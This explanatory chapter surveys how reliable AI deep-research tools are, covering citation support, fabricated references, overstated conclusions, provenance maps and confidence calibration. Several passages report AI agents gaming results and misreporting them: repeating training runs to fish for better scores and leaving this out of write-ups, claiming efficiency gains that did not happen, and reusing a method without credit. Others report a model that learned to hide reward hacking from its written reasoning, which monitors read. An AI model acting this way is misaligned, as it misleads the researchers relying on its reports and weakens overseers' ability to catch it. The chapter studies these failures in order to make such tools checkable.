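When GPT-5.2 replaced Gemini 3 Pro as the judge on DRACO, every system's overall score fell by 15 to 24 points, although the top four kept their order. Perplexity's own product came first under every judge. Rankings from such benchmarks are therefore more informative than the percentages. *DRBench Pro* (2026) cautions that comparisons between benchmarks have to allow for differences in settings, model versions and definitions.

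Error rates also depend on whether whole responses or individual statements are counted. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites work by Wu and colleagues in which 50% to 90% of models' responses were not fully supported by their sources. One unsupported statement is enough to fail a whole response, which makes this range look far worse than the other figures. When statements were counted individually, about 30% of those GPT-4o wrote with web search lacked support.

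### What the rates mean for a 40-claim report

The best result that Onweller and colleagues recorded was 77% support. At that rate, about 9 of the 40 claims about the supplement would be unsupported. The number would be about 21 at GPT-5.4's 48%, and 4 at the 90% that Du and colleagues measured for Perplexity. A researcher could reasonably plan for between 4 and 20 unsupported claims, depending on the tool and on how strict they need to be.

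An unbacked claim may still be true. Better quotations could have supported most of Opus 5's guideline answers, and most of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were faulty citations to real material. If AI-Q's proportions held for the supplement report, about three of its nine unbacked claims would be invented, and the other six would have support somewhere in what the agent had read. The researcher can't tell in advance which nine are unbacked, so she has to check all 40 claims, which takes more than three hours at five minutes each.

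### Finding and repairing dead or invented references

Software can do much more about references with broken links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten models and agents and found that between 5% and 18% did not work. They looked up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed and they classed the link as stale. They classed the rest, 3% to 13% of all links, as invented.

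Distinguishing stale links from invented ones helps with repair, because only a stale link can have an archived copy. About two-thirds of the broken links from OpenAI's Deep Research were stale, while every broken link from GPT-4.1 appeared to be invented. These proportions are less certain than the total number of broken links, because the archive is incomplete and a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as invented.

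Rao and colleagues turned the procedure into a small free tool, urlhealth, and let three models use it to check and correct their own links. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By another count in the same paper, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links were apparently invented after correction. The tool could not classify about a fifth of the links from GPT-5.1 and Claude, often because a publisher blocked automated visits or charged for access. When the team opened a sample of these links in a real browser, 89% were live or just blocked.

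A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in one case over 14 rounds. For a model like that, the software could delete the failed links.

References without links can instead be checked against bibliographic databases. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for academic references without requiring them to search, and compared the results with three such databases. Each reference received a score out of 100, with up to 60 points for the similarity of the title and up to 20 each for the authors and the year. Giving the title the most weight is useful because invented references often attach real authors to a made-up title. Between 11% and 57% of references scored below the 80 points needed for a confirmed match.

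The true rates of fabrication are lower than that. References with 65 to 79 points counted as invented, but 71 out of a sample of 75 were real, as were 8 of 75 with lower scores. Most of the models were also small or inexpensive. Naser still found two useful warning signs. Works that at least three models named were real 95.6% of the time, and every model invented more references when asked for recent literature than when asked for classics.

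AI tools that search have largely stopped inventing references. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other deep research systems invented none in five runs each. But fabricated references still reach print, so editors and authors need ways to correct them.

Repairing references can do harm if the software always proposes a correction. *CiteAnchor* (2026) describes a system that takes corrected details from database records rather than from a model's answer, and that proposes nothing if it cannot identify the source. For references with no recoverable source, it correctly withheld a correction in 92.4% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna with ordinary web search did so in only 31.0%, and otherwise replaced the invented paper with a real but wrong one, which is worse because the new reference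 will pass any check that the paper exists. Because CiteAnchor is more cautious, it also proposed a source for fewer of the references that could be repaired, 65.9% compared with 85.3% for web search.

None of these methods tests whether the source supports the claim. A model that has to replace a dead link may pick any live page on the same subject. If that page doesn't support the claim, the error would be harder to notice than a dead link.

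### What citation checks miss

A report whose citations are all sound can still leave out important papers. The deep research systems that invented no references also had to find papers that experts had chosen on how calcium binds to a muscle protein, and the best of them, Opus 4.8, missed about half. Across runs of the same prompt, it found anywhere from 37% to 74% of the experts' papers. A researcher who ran the supplement question only once could not tell whether she had a good run or a bad one.

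Reports can also overgeneralise. Suppose three trials found that the supplement helped stressed office workers over eight weeks, and a fourth found no effect in patients with diagnosed anxiety. A report could cite all three positive trials for the claim that "the supplement reduces anxiety", and each would give it some support. Checking the citations one at a time could miss the error, which is in how the report weighed the evidence as a whole.

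Singha Roy and colleagues call this "smoothing" and built a test for it. Their software first extracts a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one AI agent searches all the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The software groups the findings by topic so that it compares only related findings, and a language model scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the wording is materially stronger than the evidence.

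The test covered seven systems on four sets of research questions. About a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more. Depending on the set, the figure was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Outright fabrication, a score of 5, was rare and made up no more than 2% of conclusions in any of the commercial systems. In one example, a report judged one approach to generating images more promising than another. A paper it cited did favour that approach in human ratings, but a table in the same paper showed it losing on an automatic benchmark.

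The test may be somewhat harsh, since an agent told to look for qualifications will find some for almost any scientific conclusion. It is also lenient in one respect, because it searches only the documents that the report cites. An agent that ignored the negative trial could therefore score better than one that cited it and played it down. Singha Roy and colleagues also suggest that agents smooth more when they read less of their sources. That may be true within a system, but it does not explain the differences between systems, because Luna opened only a fifth of the pages it cited and still had one of the lowest rates of smoothing.

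Overstating how closely earlier work matches a new idea is a version of this fault to which researchers are especially exposed. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), AI systems received a set of papers and assessed whether anyone had already studied a given question. They claimed 38 times that a paper was a near match, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. The papers were real and on a related subject, so checking links and relevance would not have caught the errors. A doctoral student who trusted the answer might have dropped a good idea.

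## What does a record of the tool's work reveal?

A researcher needs a record of the tool's work to find out whether the tool ran a search and ignored the results, or changed its measure of success halfway through. Checking citations cannot reveal this because it tests only the finished report.

### Supervising the process

Ought, the lab that built Elicit, made an early case for AI tools whose steps people can inspect. It distinguished between supervising a machine-learning system's outcomes, by adjusting the whole system until its final results score well, and supervising its process, by checking that each step suits its purpose. Ought expected most systems to combine the two and wanted them to rely more on process supervision.

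One reason was a lack of feedback. A chess program can learn from millions of wins and losses, but nobody has comparable data for literature reviews, because the true effect of a supplement may stay unknown for years. People trust a good review because they can see that the reviewers searched widely and combined the trials sensibly. The other reason was that a system trained to earn high ratings learns to write reports that seem good to the raters but are not always good. Ought expected this gap to become more dangerous as systems grew more capable.

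Process supervision requires splitting a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. For the supplement question, one component might find the trials, another extract the dose and outcome from each, and another judge how well each trial was run. A researcher can then check an extracted dose against a single paper in a few minutes, without knowing whether the supplement works. The early version of Elicit worked this way, searching, ranking, summarising and filling in columns as separate operations.

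The approach may reduce performance. Ought acknowledged that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on the final result had overtaken systems built from separate parts. A tool with a thousand small steps may also be harder to predict than one trained for a single, well-specified outcome.

A more serious objection is that every step can look sound even when the conclusion is wrong. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an outside evaluation of The AI Scientist. The agent set out to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. It wrote a new training schedule, ran it and measured the results. Accuracy rose, but training took 23% more computation and 18% more time. The agent's paper still claimed improved efficiency and gave accuracy as the main evidence. Someone who checked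 the code and the measurements separately could have approved both. The system's reviewing component checked whether the paper was internally consistent, not whether the work had met the original goal.

Comparing the conclusion with the original question is also a step, and developers can supervise it like any other. Rasheed and colleagues propose storing the goal and its constraints in a form that software can query, instead of leaving them in a long prompt where the model may lose track of them. Software can then check a goal such as "reduce computation", and a 23% increase in computation fails the check. This works well for goals that software can measure, but "weigh the evidence fairly" is not one of them, so a person still has to compare the conclusion with the evidence as a whole.

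### What each kind of record lets a user check

An action log lists what the software did, including its search queries, the pages it opened and the code it ran. With a log for the supplement report, the researcher could see that the agent had opened only the abstract of a key trial, and she could repeat a calculation. She could not learn from the log which page claim 17 came from, or why the agent had set aside a negative trial.

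A model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is text it generates on the way to an answer. It might include the claim that the negative trial had too few participants, which the researcher could check. But the reasoning is also model output, and even a plausible explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what determined the answer.

An evidence map links each claim to the passages or calculations behind it. A researcher can go straight from a claim to a sentence in a trial report, for example, and judge whether the sentence supports the claim. But if the map contains only the evidence the agent used, she cannot see what the agent left out.

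### Mapping claims to evidence

Rasheed and colleagues argue that developers should build research agents for claim-level auditability. They call an agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using only the output, the cited sources and a structured map of the evidence. An agent fails this test if reviewers have to rerun experiments or piece its reasoning together from logs.

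Existing standards do not go this far. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes where data came from in terms of entities (such as a web page or a draft), activities (such as summarising) and agents (the people or software responsible). A PROV record could show that a particular model produced the draft by summarising a particular trial report, but not whether the trial supported or contradicted claim 17.

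Rasheed and colleagues build on PROV by storing the meaning of each connection. Their map has an entry for every source, with its address, the relevant excerpt and a timestamp. Each reasoning step has an entry with the inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the model that made it. Each claim has an entry with its wording and its place in the report. Labelled links show whether one entry supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. Every "supports" link also has a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the evidence implies the claim.

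The explicit "contradicts" label matters because many search systems rank passages by how similar their content is to the query. A trial that found a benefit and a trial that found none are both very similar to the query "does this supplement reduce anxiety?", so the search returns both without marking the disagreement. The language model that reads the passages afterwards can distinguish a positive result from a negative one, so Rasheed and colleagues overstate the problem when they call it a mathematical limit that larger models cannot fix. The map makes the model record the disagreement where a reader can find it.

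The paper proposes four measures, which can be applied to the supplement report:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to sources. If 36 of the 40 claims have a complete path, coverage is 90%.
- Provenance soundness is the share of claim–source pairs in which the support score exceeds a chosen threshold. If the report has 50 such pairs and 30 pass, soundness is 60%.
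- Contradiction transparency is the share of real conflicts between sources that the report discloses. If one negative trial conflicts with three positive ones and the report mentions none of this, the score is 0 out of 3.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

Contradiction transparency is the most useful addition, because a report can score zero on it even if every citation is accurate. It is also the hardest to calculate, because someone must already know all the real conflicts. Soundness scores each source separately, a weakness it shares with the citation tests by Onweller and colleagues. For audit effort, the paper suggests counting the steps and sources on a claim's path as a quick substitute for timing experts, but a single statistical step can take longer to check than ten quotations.

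A deeper problem is that the entries for reasoning steps may not be faithful to the model's actual inference. Rasheed and colleagues point out that this inference happens in numerical activity that vanishes once the text appears. An entry describing it is therefore another piece of written reasoning. The excerpts and links are more dependable because a reader can compare them with the sources.

The paper is a proposal, and its scores come from a small worked example. Some working systems already store part of what it proposes. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves an exact quotation, the source's address and the search task for every finding. The agent stores these records without further processing by a language model, so later rewriting cannot corrupt them. When a new finding contradicts an earlier one, the agent keeps both and lists the conflict. Zhao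 and colleagues mainly measured the quality of the finished reports, which improved, so the effect on checking time is still unknown.

### Tracing a bad citation to its cause

Records of intermediate work also help developers find the component that introduced an error. Hirsch and colleagues did this for three open-source research agents by judging each component only against the material it had received. If a searcher misreads a trial and the orchestrator repeats the mistake, this method attributes the error to the searcher.

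To test a sentence, a language model first collects every passage in the component's input that supports it. The software then removes the passages that have no citation, then those whose citations do not appear with the sentence. At each stage, it checks whether the remaining passages fully support the sentence, and the stage at which support fails identifies the type of mistake. If a sentence in the final report is faulty, the software can trace its supporting passages back to the component that wrote them and repeat the test there.

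A developer who only tests components separately may repair the wrong one first, because a component's error rate doesn't show how many of its errors reach the finished report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the researcher component made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator in only 30.9%, but tracing the errors in the final report showed that the orchestrator had introduced most of them. A mistake in the researcher's notes does no harm if the orchestrator never uses that note.

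The tracing is imperfect. The software's choice of supporting passages agreed with human judgement on 75% of the relevant sentences. If errors at each stage are independent, tracing a fault back through two components would succeed only about 56% of the time. The finding about the orchestrator is more reliable, because the orchestrator is the last component and the software does not have to trace faults far to reach it.

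Most users cannot do this kind of tracing themselves. It requires a record of everything each component received and produced, and Hirsch and colleagues had to write separate software to extract that record from each system. A researcher using a commercial tool usually has only the final report and whatever log the company chooses to show.

### Kosmos: links from every statement

Kosmos, an AI scientist from Edison Scientific, links claims to evidence in large research projects. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that it works for up to 12 hours from a dataset and a research goal. In an average run, it launches a data-analysis agent 166 times and a literature-search agent 36 times, executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. The agents share results through a common store of findings. Every statement in the final reports cites either a paper or a Jupyter notebook,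 a file containing code and its output.

The company asked scientists to evaluate 102 statements from three reports. They used a different method for each type of statement.

| Type of statement | What the evaluators did | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis on the same data | 85.5% |
| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | Judged whether the inference was reasonable | 57.9% |
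| All statements | | 79.4% |

These percentages match 47 of 55 data-analysis statements, 23 of 28 literature statements and 11 of 19 interpretations. With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%, but it is probably lower than the other two rates. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

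The figure for interpretations may also be too high, because the evaluators had to assume the findings behind each interpretation were correct. If an interpretation rests on one data analysis and the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that both are correct is 0.855 times 0.579, or about 50%. Interpretations are the statements that a busy reader is most likely to remember and repeat.

Evaluators were instructed not to open the linked citations or use them as evidence, and the company withheld the original code and cited papers. This made the accuracy figures more independent, since an evaluator could not simply follow the agent's own working. But it also means the study cannot show how many errors the links would have helped people catch, or how often a linked source supported its statement.

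In one rejected statement, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in the brains of mice. An evaluator who redid the analysis concluded that the agent had mixed up the values for some of the mice, and found only a weak correlation that was not significant. A reader who followed a link to the notebook would have found a real calculation that used the wrong numbers, and would have had to compare those numbers with the original data to find the error.

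Another rejected statement was an interpretation. Kosmos had found that one type of fat made up 31.0% of a group of membrane fats in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm, and inferred that the change might help preserve the membranes. The evaluator objected that untreated mice were in between, at 30.6%, and that the difference might be too small to matter. Opening the notebook would not have exposed this weakness, because it was in the inference and the numbers were already in the report.

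The links are more useful for finding which methods the agent used and where they failed. In a study of scarring in the heart, the record of one run shows that a genetic analysis failed, partly because the dataset stored many very small probabilities as zero. Kosmos switched to a different method without repairing the analysis. An expert who reads that record knows which result to examine more closely. In the same study, Kosmos proposed that a genetic variant disrupts a particular binding site. The team checked existing databases and found no predicted site at that position, which nobody could have learned from Kosmos's own files.

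Checking everything would take a long time. A typical set of results contains three or four main findings, each with about 25 claims that draw on eight or nine agent runs. If an expert needs two hours for one data analysis, as Mitchener and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper, repeating all the work behind a single finding could take 16 to 18 hours. They acknowledge that although every claim is traceable, there is no reliable automatic way to tell whether it is accurate, new and important.

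The links also leave out most of the work. Four findings with nine runs each would draw on at most 36 of the roughly 200 agent runs. Many of the others were probably dead ends or early exploration, but one of them could have contradicted the conclusion. The report would not link to that run, so a reader would need the full action log to find it.

### When a tool's own account misleads

Many users will read only the tool's summary of its work, and experiments on AI research agents show that this can be a poor guide to what the tool did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips. Each model had to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently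 published and that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjustments, and Fable 5's gave no improvement.

Both write-ups presented the results as better than they were. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. This can make a useless method look good. If scores are normally distributed around the method's true level, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above it. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out.

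The transcripts revealed more than the write-ups. According to Owen and Bye, they show that both models recognised that the repeats would falsely raise their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the model in training). It is unclear whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In each case, the remedy for someone who relies on the results is to count the runs.

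The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were, describing the mechanisms in detail but barely acknowledging the earlier work that the models had drawn on in their reasoning. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the human method in its training data. It based its solution on a partial copy of that method without saying so, but Epoch found that it had searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation. Owen and Bye note that the first two write-ups were not directly untrue. Because the problem was what they omitted, a reader who checked every sentence for accuracy could still have come away with the wrong impression.

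In these cases, the written reasoning showed what the write-ups left out. It may not always do so, because training can change what a model writes without improving what it does. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate the effect of applying training directly to a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing run in which the model engaged in reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

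During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. Someone who only counted those terms in the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased.

The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training. If the model made 100 hacks at the start, and hacks increased by the same 26% as those features, the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Reading the reasoning at the end of training would still have exposed most of the hacks, but missed more than a third.

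A comparison run suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions of hacks. When the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout. This evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Models also differ in how well they can control what appears in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability, and that nobody knew about this ability at the model's release because the benchmark did not yet exist. The more control a model has, the less a user can infer from finding nothing suspicious in its reasoning.

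The same thing could happen with research tools. If developers penalise an agent for writing that it will repeat an analysis until the result looks better, the agent may still repeat the analysis but stop writing that it will. A count of the runs is safer evidence than what the agent writes, as long as ordinary software records each run and the model cannot edit the log.

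## Should the tool say how sure it is?

Reading the log behind each of the 40 claims about the supplement would take the researcher days. A confidence mark beside each claim, such as "95% sure", could show her where to look first, if the marks are accurate. Early deep research agents were bad at showing how sure they were. When OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025, it admitted that the agent often failed to convey uncertainty, Futurism reported. FutureSearch, a company that tested the agent, found that it often gave wrong answers confidently.

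### Measuring calibration

Confidence calibration is the agreement between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right. To measure it, an evaluator groups claims by their stated confidence and counts how many in each group are true. For the supplement report, the count might look like this:

| Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 17 | 85% | 10 points |
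| 80% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 20 points |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 points |

Of the ten claims marked 80% sure, six are true, a gap of 20 points. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of claims. Here it is (20 × 10 + 10 × 20 + 10 × 10) ÷ 40, or 12.5 points. A perfectly calibrated tool would score zero.

As with a researcher's trust, calibration on average is not enough. A tool that marks all 40 claims 90% sure has a calibration error of zero if exactly 36 of them are true, no matter which. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the marks separate true claims from false ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence mark than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. The tool in the table scores 0.69, and the one that marks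 everything 90% scores 0.5.

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *DualStake* with a small research agent that answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent was right only 37% of the time, and its average gap was 52 points. A standard statistical rescaling of its confidence scores cut the gap to 15 points, but the AUC stayed close to chance (0.55 before and 0.54 after). The team then trained the model with a reward for confidence in right answers and an equal penalty for confidence in wrong ones. Training left a gap of 18 points but raised the AUC to 0.71 with no loss of accuracy. Despite its slightly larger calibration error, the trained agent is clearly better than the rescaled one for a researcher deciding what to check.

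### Where a confidence score can come from

The signal that takes the least computation is the probability that the model calculates for each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that these probabilities mix uncertainty about the wording with uncertainty about the meaning. A model could put all its probability on one dose but split it between "600 mg" and "0.6 g". Multiplying the token probabilities to score a whole answer also tends to give longer answers lower scores. If every token has a probability of 99%, the product over a 1,000-token answer is about 1 in 23,000, whether or not the answer is right.

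*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) compared several confidence signals on scientific and mathematical questions, using 685,000 responses from up to 20 openly available models. Token probabilities did poorly. In many models, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant had pushed nearly all the probability onto a single answer, so the score was almost the same for every question. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this, because they no longer contain the information needed to distinguish likely correct answers from likely wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which consider several options in their written reasoning, largely avoided this problem.

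A developer can also prompt the model to rate its confidence, even when the company does not release token probabilities. In tests by Müller and colleagues, most models gave one of a few high scores, and for models trained as ordinary assistants, these scores had no relation to accuracy.

Some commercial models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of these models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and a model gets its best expected score by stating its real belief. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. Guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the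 same as the one human volunteer. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

The paper concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is weak, because its Brier score equals Opus 4.6's to three decimal places, and the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. The spread between models is more informative, and shows that a stated "90% sure" can be useful from one model and useless from another made by the same company.

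Xu and colleagues found that confidence scores were better calibrated when they asked for the scores after the last search but before the answer. After writing its answer, the small model gave a confidence score of "9" the same probability (0.57) whether the answer was right or wrong. But the earlier scores were not always better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A tool can estimate its confidence from how often the model gives the same answer to a repeated question, instead of relying on the model's own statement of how sure it is. If the tool asks for a trial's dose ten times and gets 600 mg eight times, its confidence in 600 mg is 80%. The tool has to recognise when differently worded answers mean the same thing. One method, semantic entropy, groups two answers if each implies the other, then measures how widely the answers spread across groups.

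Müller and colleagues applied four methods to long answers. Only agreement over ten runs was well calibrated, and this held even on questions that require expert reasoning. The method takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. That could easily happen in a literature review, where the model might read the same misleading abstract in all ten runs. The test also used questions with a multiple-choice or numerical answer. It would be much harder for software to decide whether ten paragraphs about a supplement agree.

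A separate checker can score an answer that another model has written, as Elicit's evaluator does. Some checkers are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes classifiers that learn to predict semantic entropy from a single run, so the model doesn't have to answer the same question repeatedly. Some developers do without a separate checker and ask the same model whether its answer is true. In tests by Müller and colleagues, many models gave almost every answer a score near 100%. The method worked better on short trivia questions, for which *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.78 with GPT-4o mini.

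Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a known answer. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) notes that a long report has no reference answer to calibrate confidence against, and proposes an agent that estimates its confidence as it writes. A developer who adds confidence marks to a report also has to state what they refer to. Agreement across ten runs is decent evidence that a paper reports a result, but no evidence that the trial was well run.

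### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that confident errors persist partly because most benchmarks don't penalize guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Since developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, they end up with models that guess. Adding a search tool does not remove the incentive, because guessing still scores higher on average than admitting doubt whenever the search finds nothing.

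*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors.

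The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the size of the penalty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect to earn

p − (1 − p)L

by answering. This is more than zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen confidence t, the examiner sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

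L = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) If the model is exactly 75% confident and the penalty is 3, its expected score for answering is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so it gains nothing by answering.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. A researcher who adds "answer only if you are more than 75% sure" to her prompt can therefore expect the model to decline more questions, but she can't assume that three-quarters of its answers near that threshold are right.

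Newer models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from October 2026, subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a model gains from answering only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54 compared with 46 for Fable 5.1. This implies that Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong and Carbon only about 5%. If the test subtracted 3 points for each wrong answer and neither model changed its answers, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. Which model is better for research depends on how much harm an error would do.

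### What readers take from an explanation

An accurate internal confidence score helps readers only if the tool conveys it to them. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) were right. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers, usually with explanations.

The models' internal confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were much worse at telling them apart, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. The explanations did not convey uncertainty that the developers could have measured.

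Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at judging whether they were right. Confidence was highest with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), lower with short ones (24 to 34 words), and lowest with a bare nine-word statement of the answer and how sure the model was. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, which is no real difference. Deep research reports run to thousands of words, so their length alone may make readers too trusting, though the experiment didn't test anything that long.

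Wording helped people judge answers when it matched the model's internal confidence. Participants' estimates of accuracy were lowest for "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these, people's estimates were closer to the true accuracy and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, so a tool that chose its phrases this way might have a different effect in use.

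The matched phrases did not help participants give better answers of their own, because participants could tell which answers were doubtful but did not know enough to correct them. A researcher is better placed because she can open the paper. But participants who rated their knowledge of a subject more highly were no better at spotting wrong answers, so expertise may not protect her if she relies on the explanation alone.

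### Choosing how to show doubt

Numbers are the easiest confidence marks to test, since anyone can count how many of the claims marked 80% were true. They also let a researcher sort the 40 claims and check the least certain first. But a figure such as 83% looks precise even if the model only uses three or four values. In prose, numbers can sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

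Verbal hedges read more naturally than numbers, and Steyvers and colleagues found experimentally that people interpret them in the right direction. But they are vague, so one reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%. A developer could limit the tool to three phrases and publish how often claims with each phrase turn out to be true.

Unlike a hedge on the whole sentence, highlighting can mark the exact part in doubt, such as a dose. But readers may respond to the colour and ignore its meaning. Li and Aral found that highlighting lowered trust whether it showed high or low confidence.

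A tool that declines to answer when it is unsure keeps doubtful answers from the reader, which matters if she tends to ignore warnings. It also withholds some right answers. Kalai and colleagues tested a rule that has the model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagree. With Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of questions, and right ones from 71% to 61%. The rule is worth using if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

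In data extraction, a tool that is unsure of a value should usually leave the cell blank, because a person can then check the paper, whereas a wrong dose may end up in the pooled result. The penalty formula can help set the confidence threshold. If a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the tool should leave the cell blank below 90% confidence, provided its confidence scores are well calibrated. In a written report, the tool should list the questions it declined to answer, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a claim was left out for lack of confidence or because nobody has studied it.

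One objection to all of these displays is that developers will protect themselves by hedging everything. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is true, but putting it on all 40 claims doesn't help the researcher judge claim 17. Measuring calibration error alone would not expose the problem because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

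Researchers should judge the marks by how well they direct checking. Of the 40 claims in the table, 12 are false. If the researcher checks the 20 claims marked 80% or 60%, she will find nine of the false ones. With only a blanket warning, she would have to choose 20 claims at random and would find six on average. The other three false claims are among those marked 95%, so she should check a few of those as well.

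## How can unreliable outputs give reliable results?

Even when a tool marks its confidence well, a researcher who checks only the doubtful claims will miss some errors. She can still get a sound result if the checks around the tool catch most of its errors, but the tool is worth using only if those checks take less effort than it saves.

### When delegating pays

Handing a task to a tool pays when

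checking + repair + expected harm of missed errors < doing the work unaided.

The expected harm from using the tool is the number of errors likely to go unnoticed, multiplied by the damage each would do. The researcher makes mistakes too, so a fair comparison also counts the harm from her own errors when she works without the tool. The tool's speed barely matters, because a report generated in two minutes saves no time if checking it takes as long as writing it.

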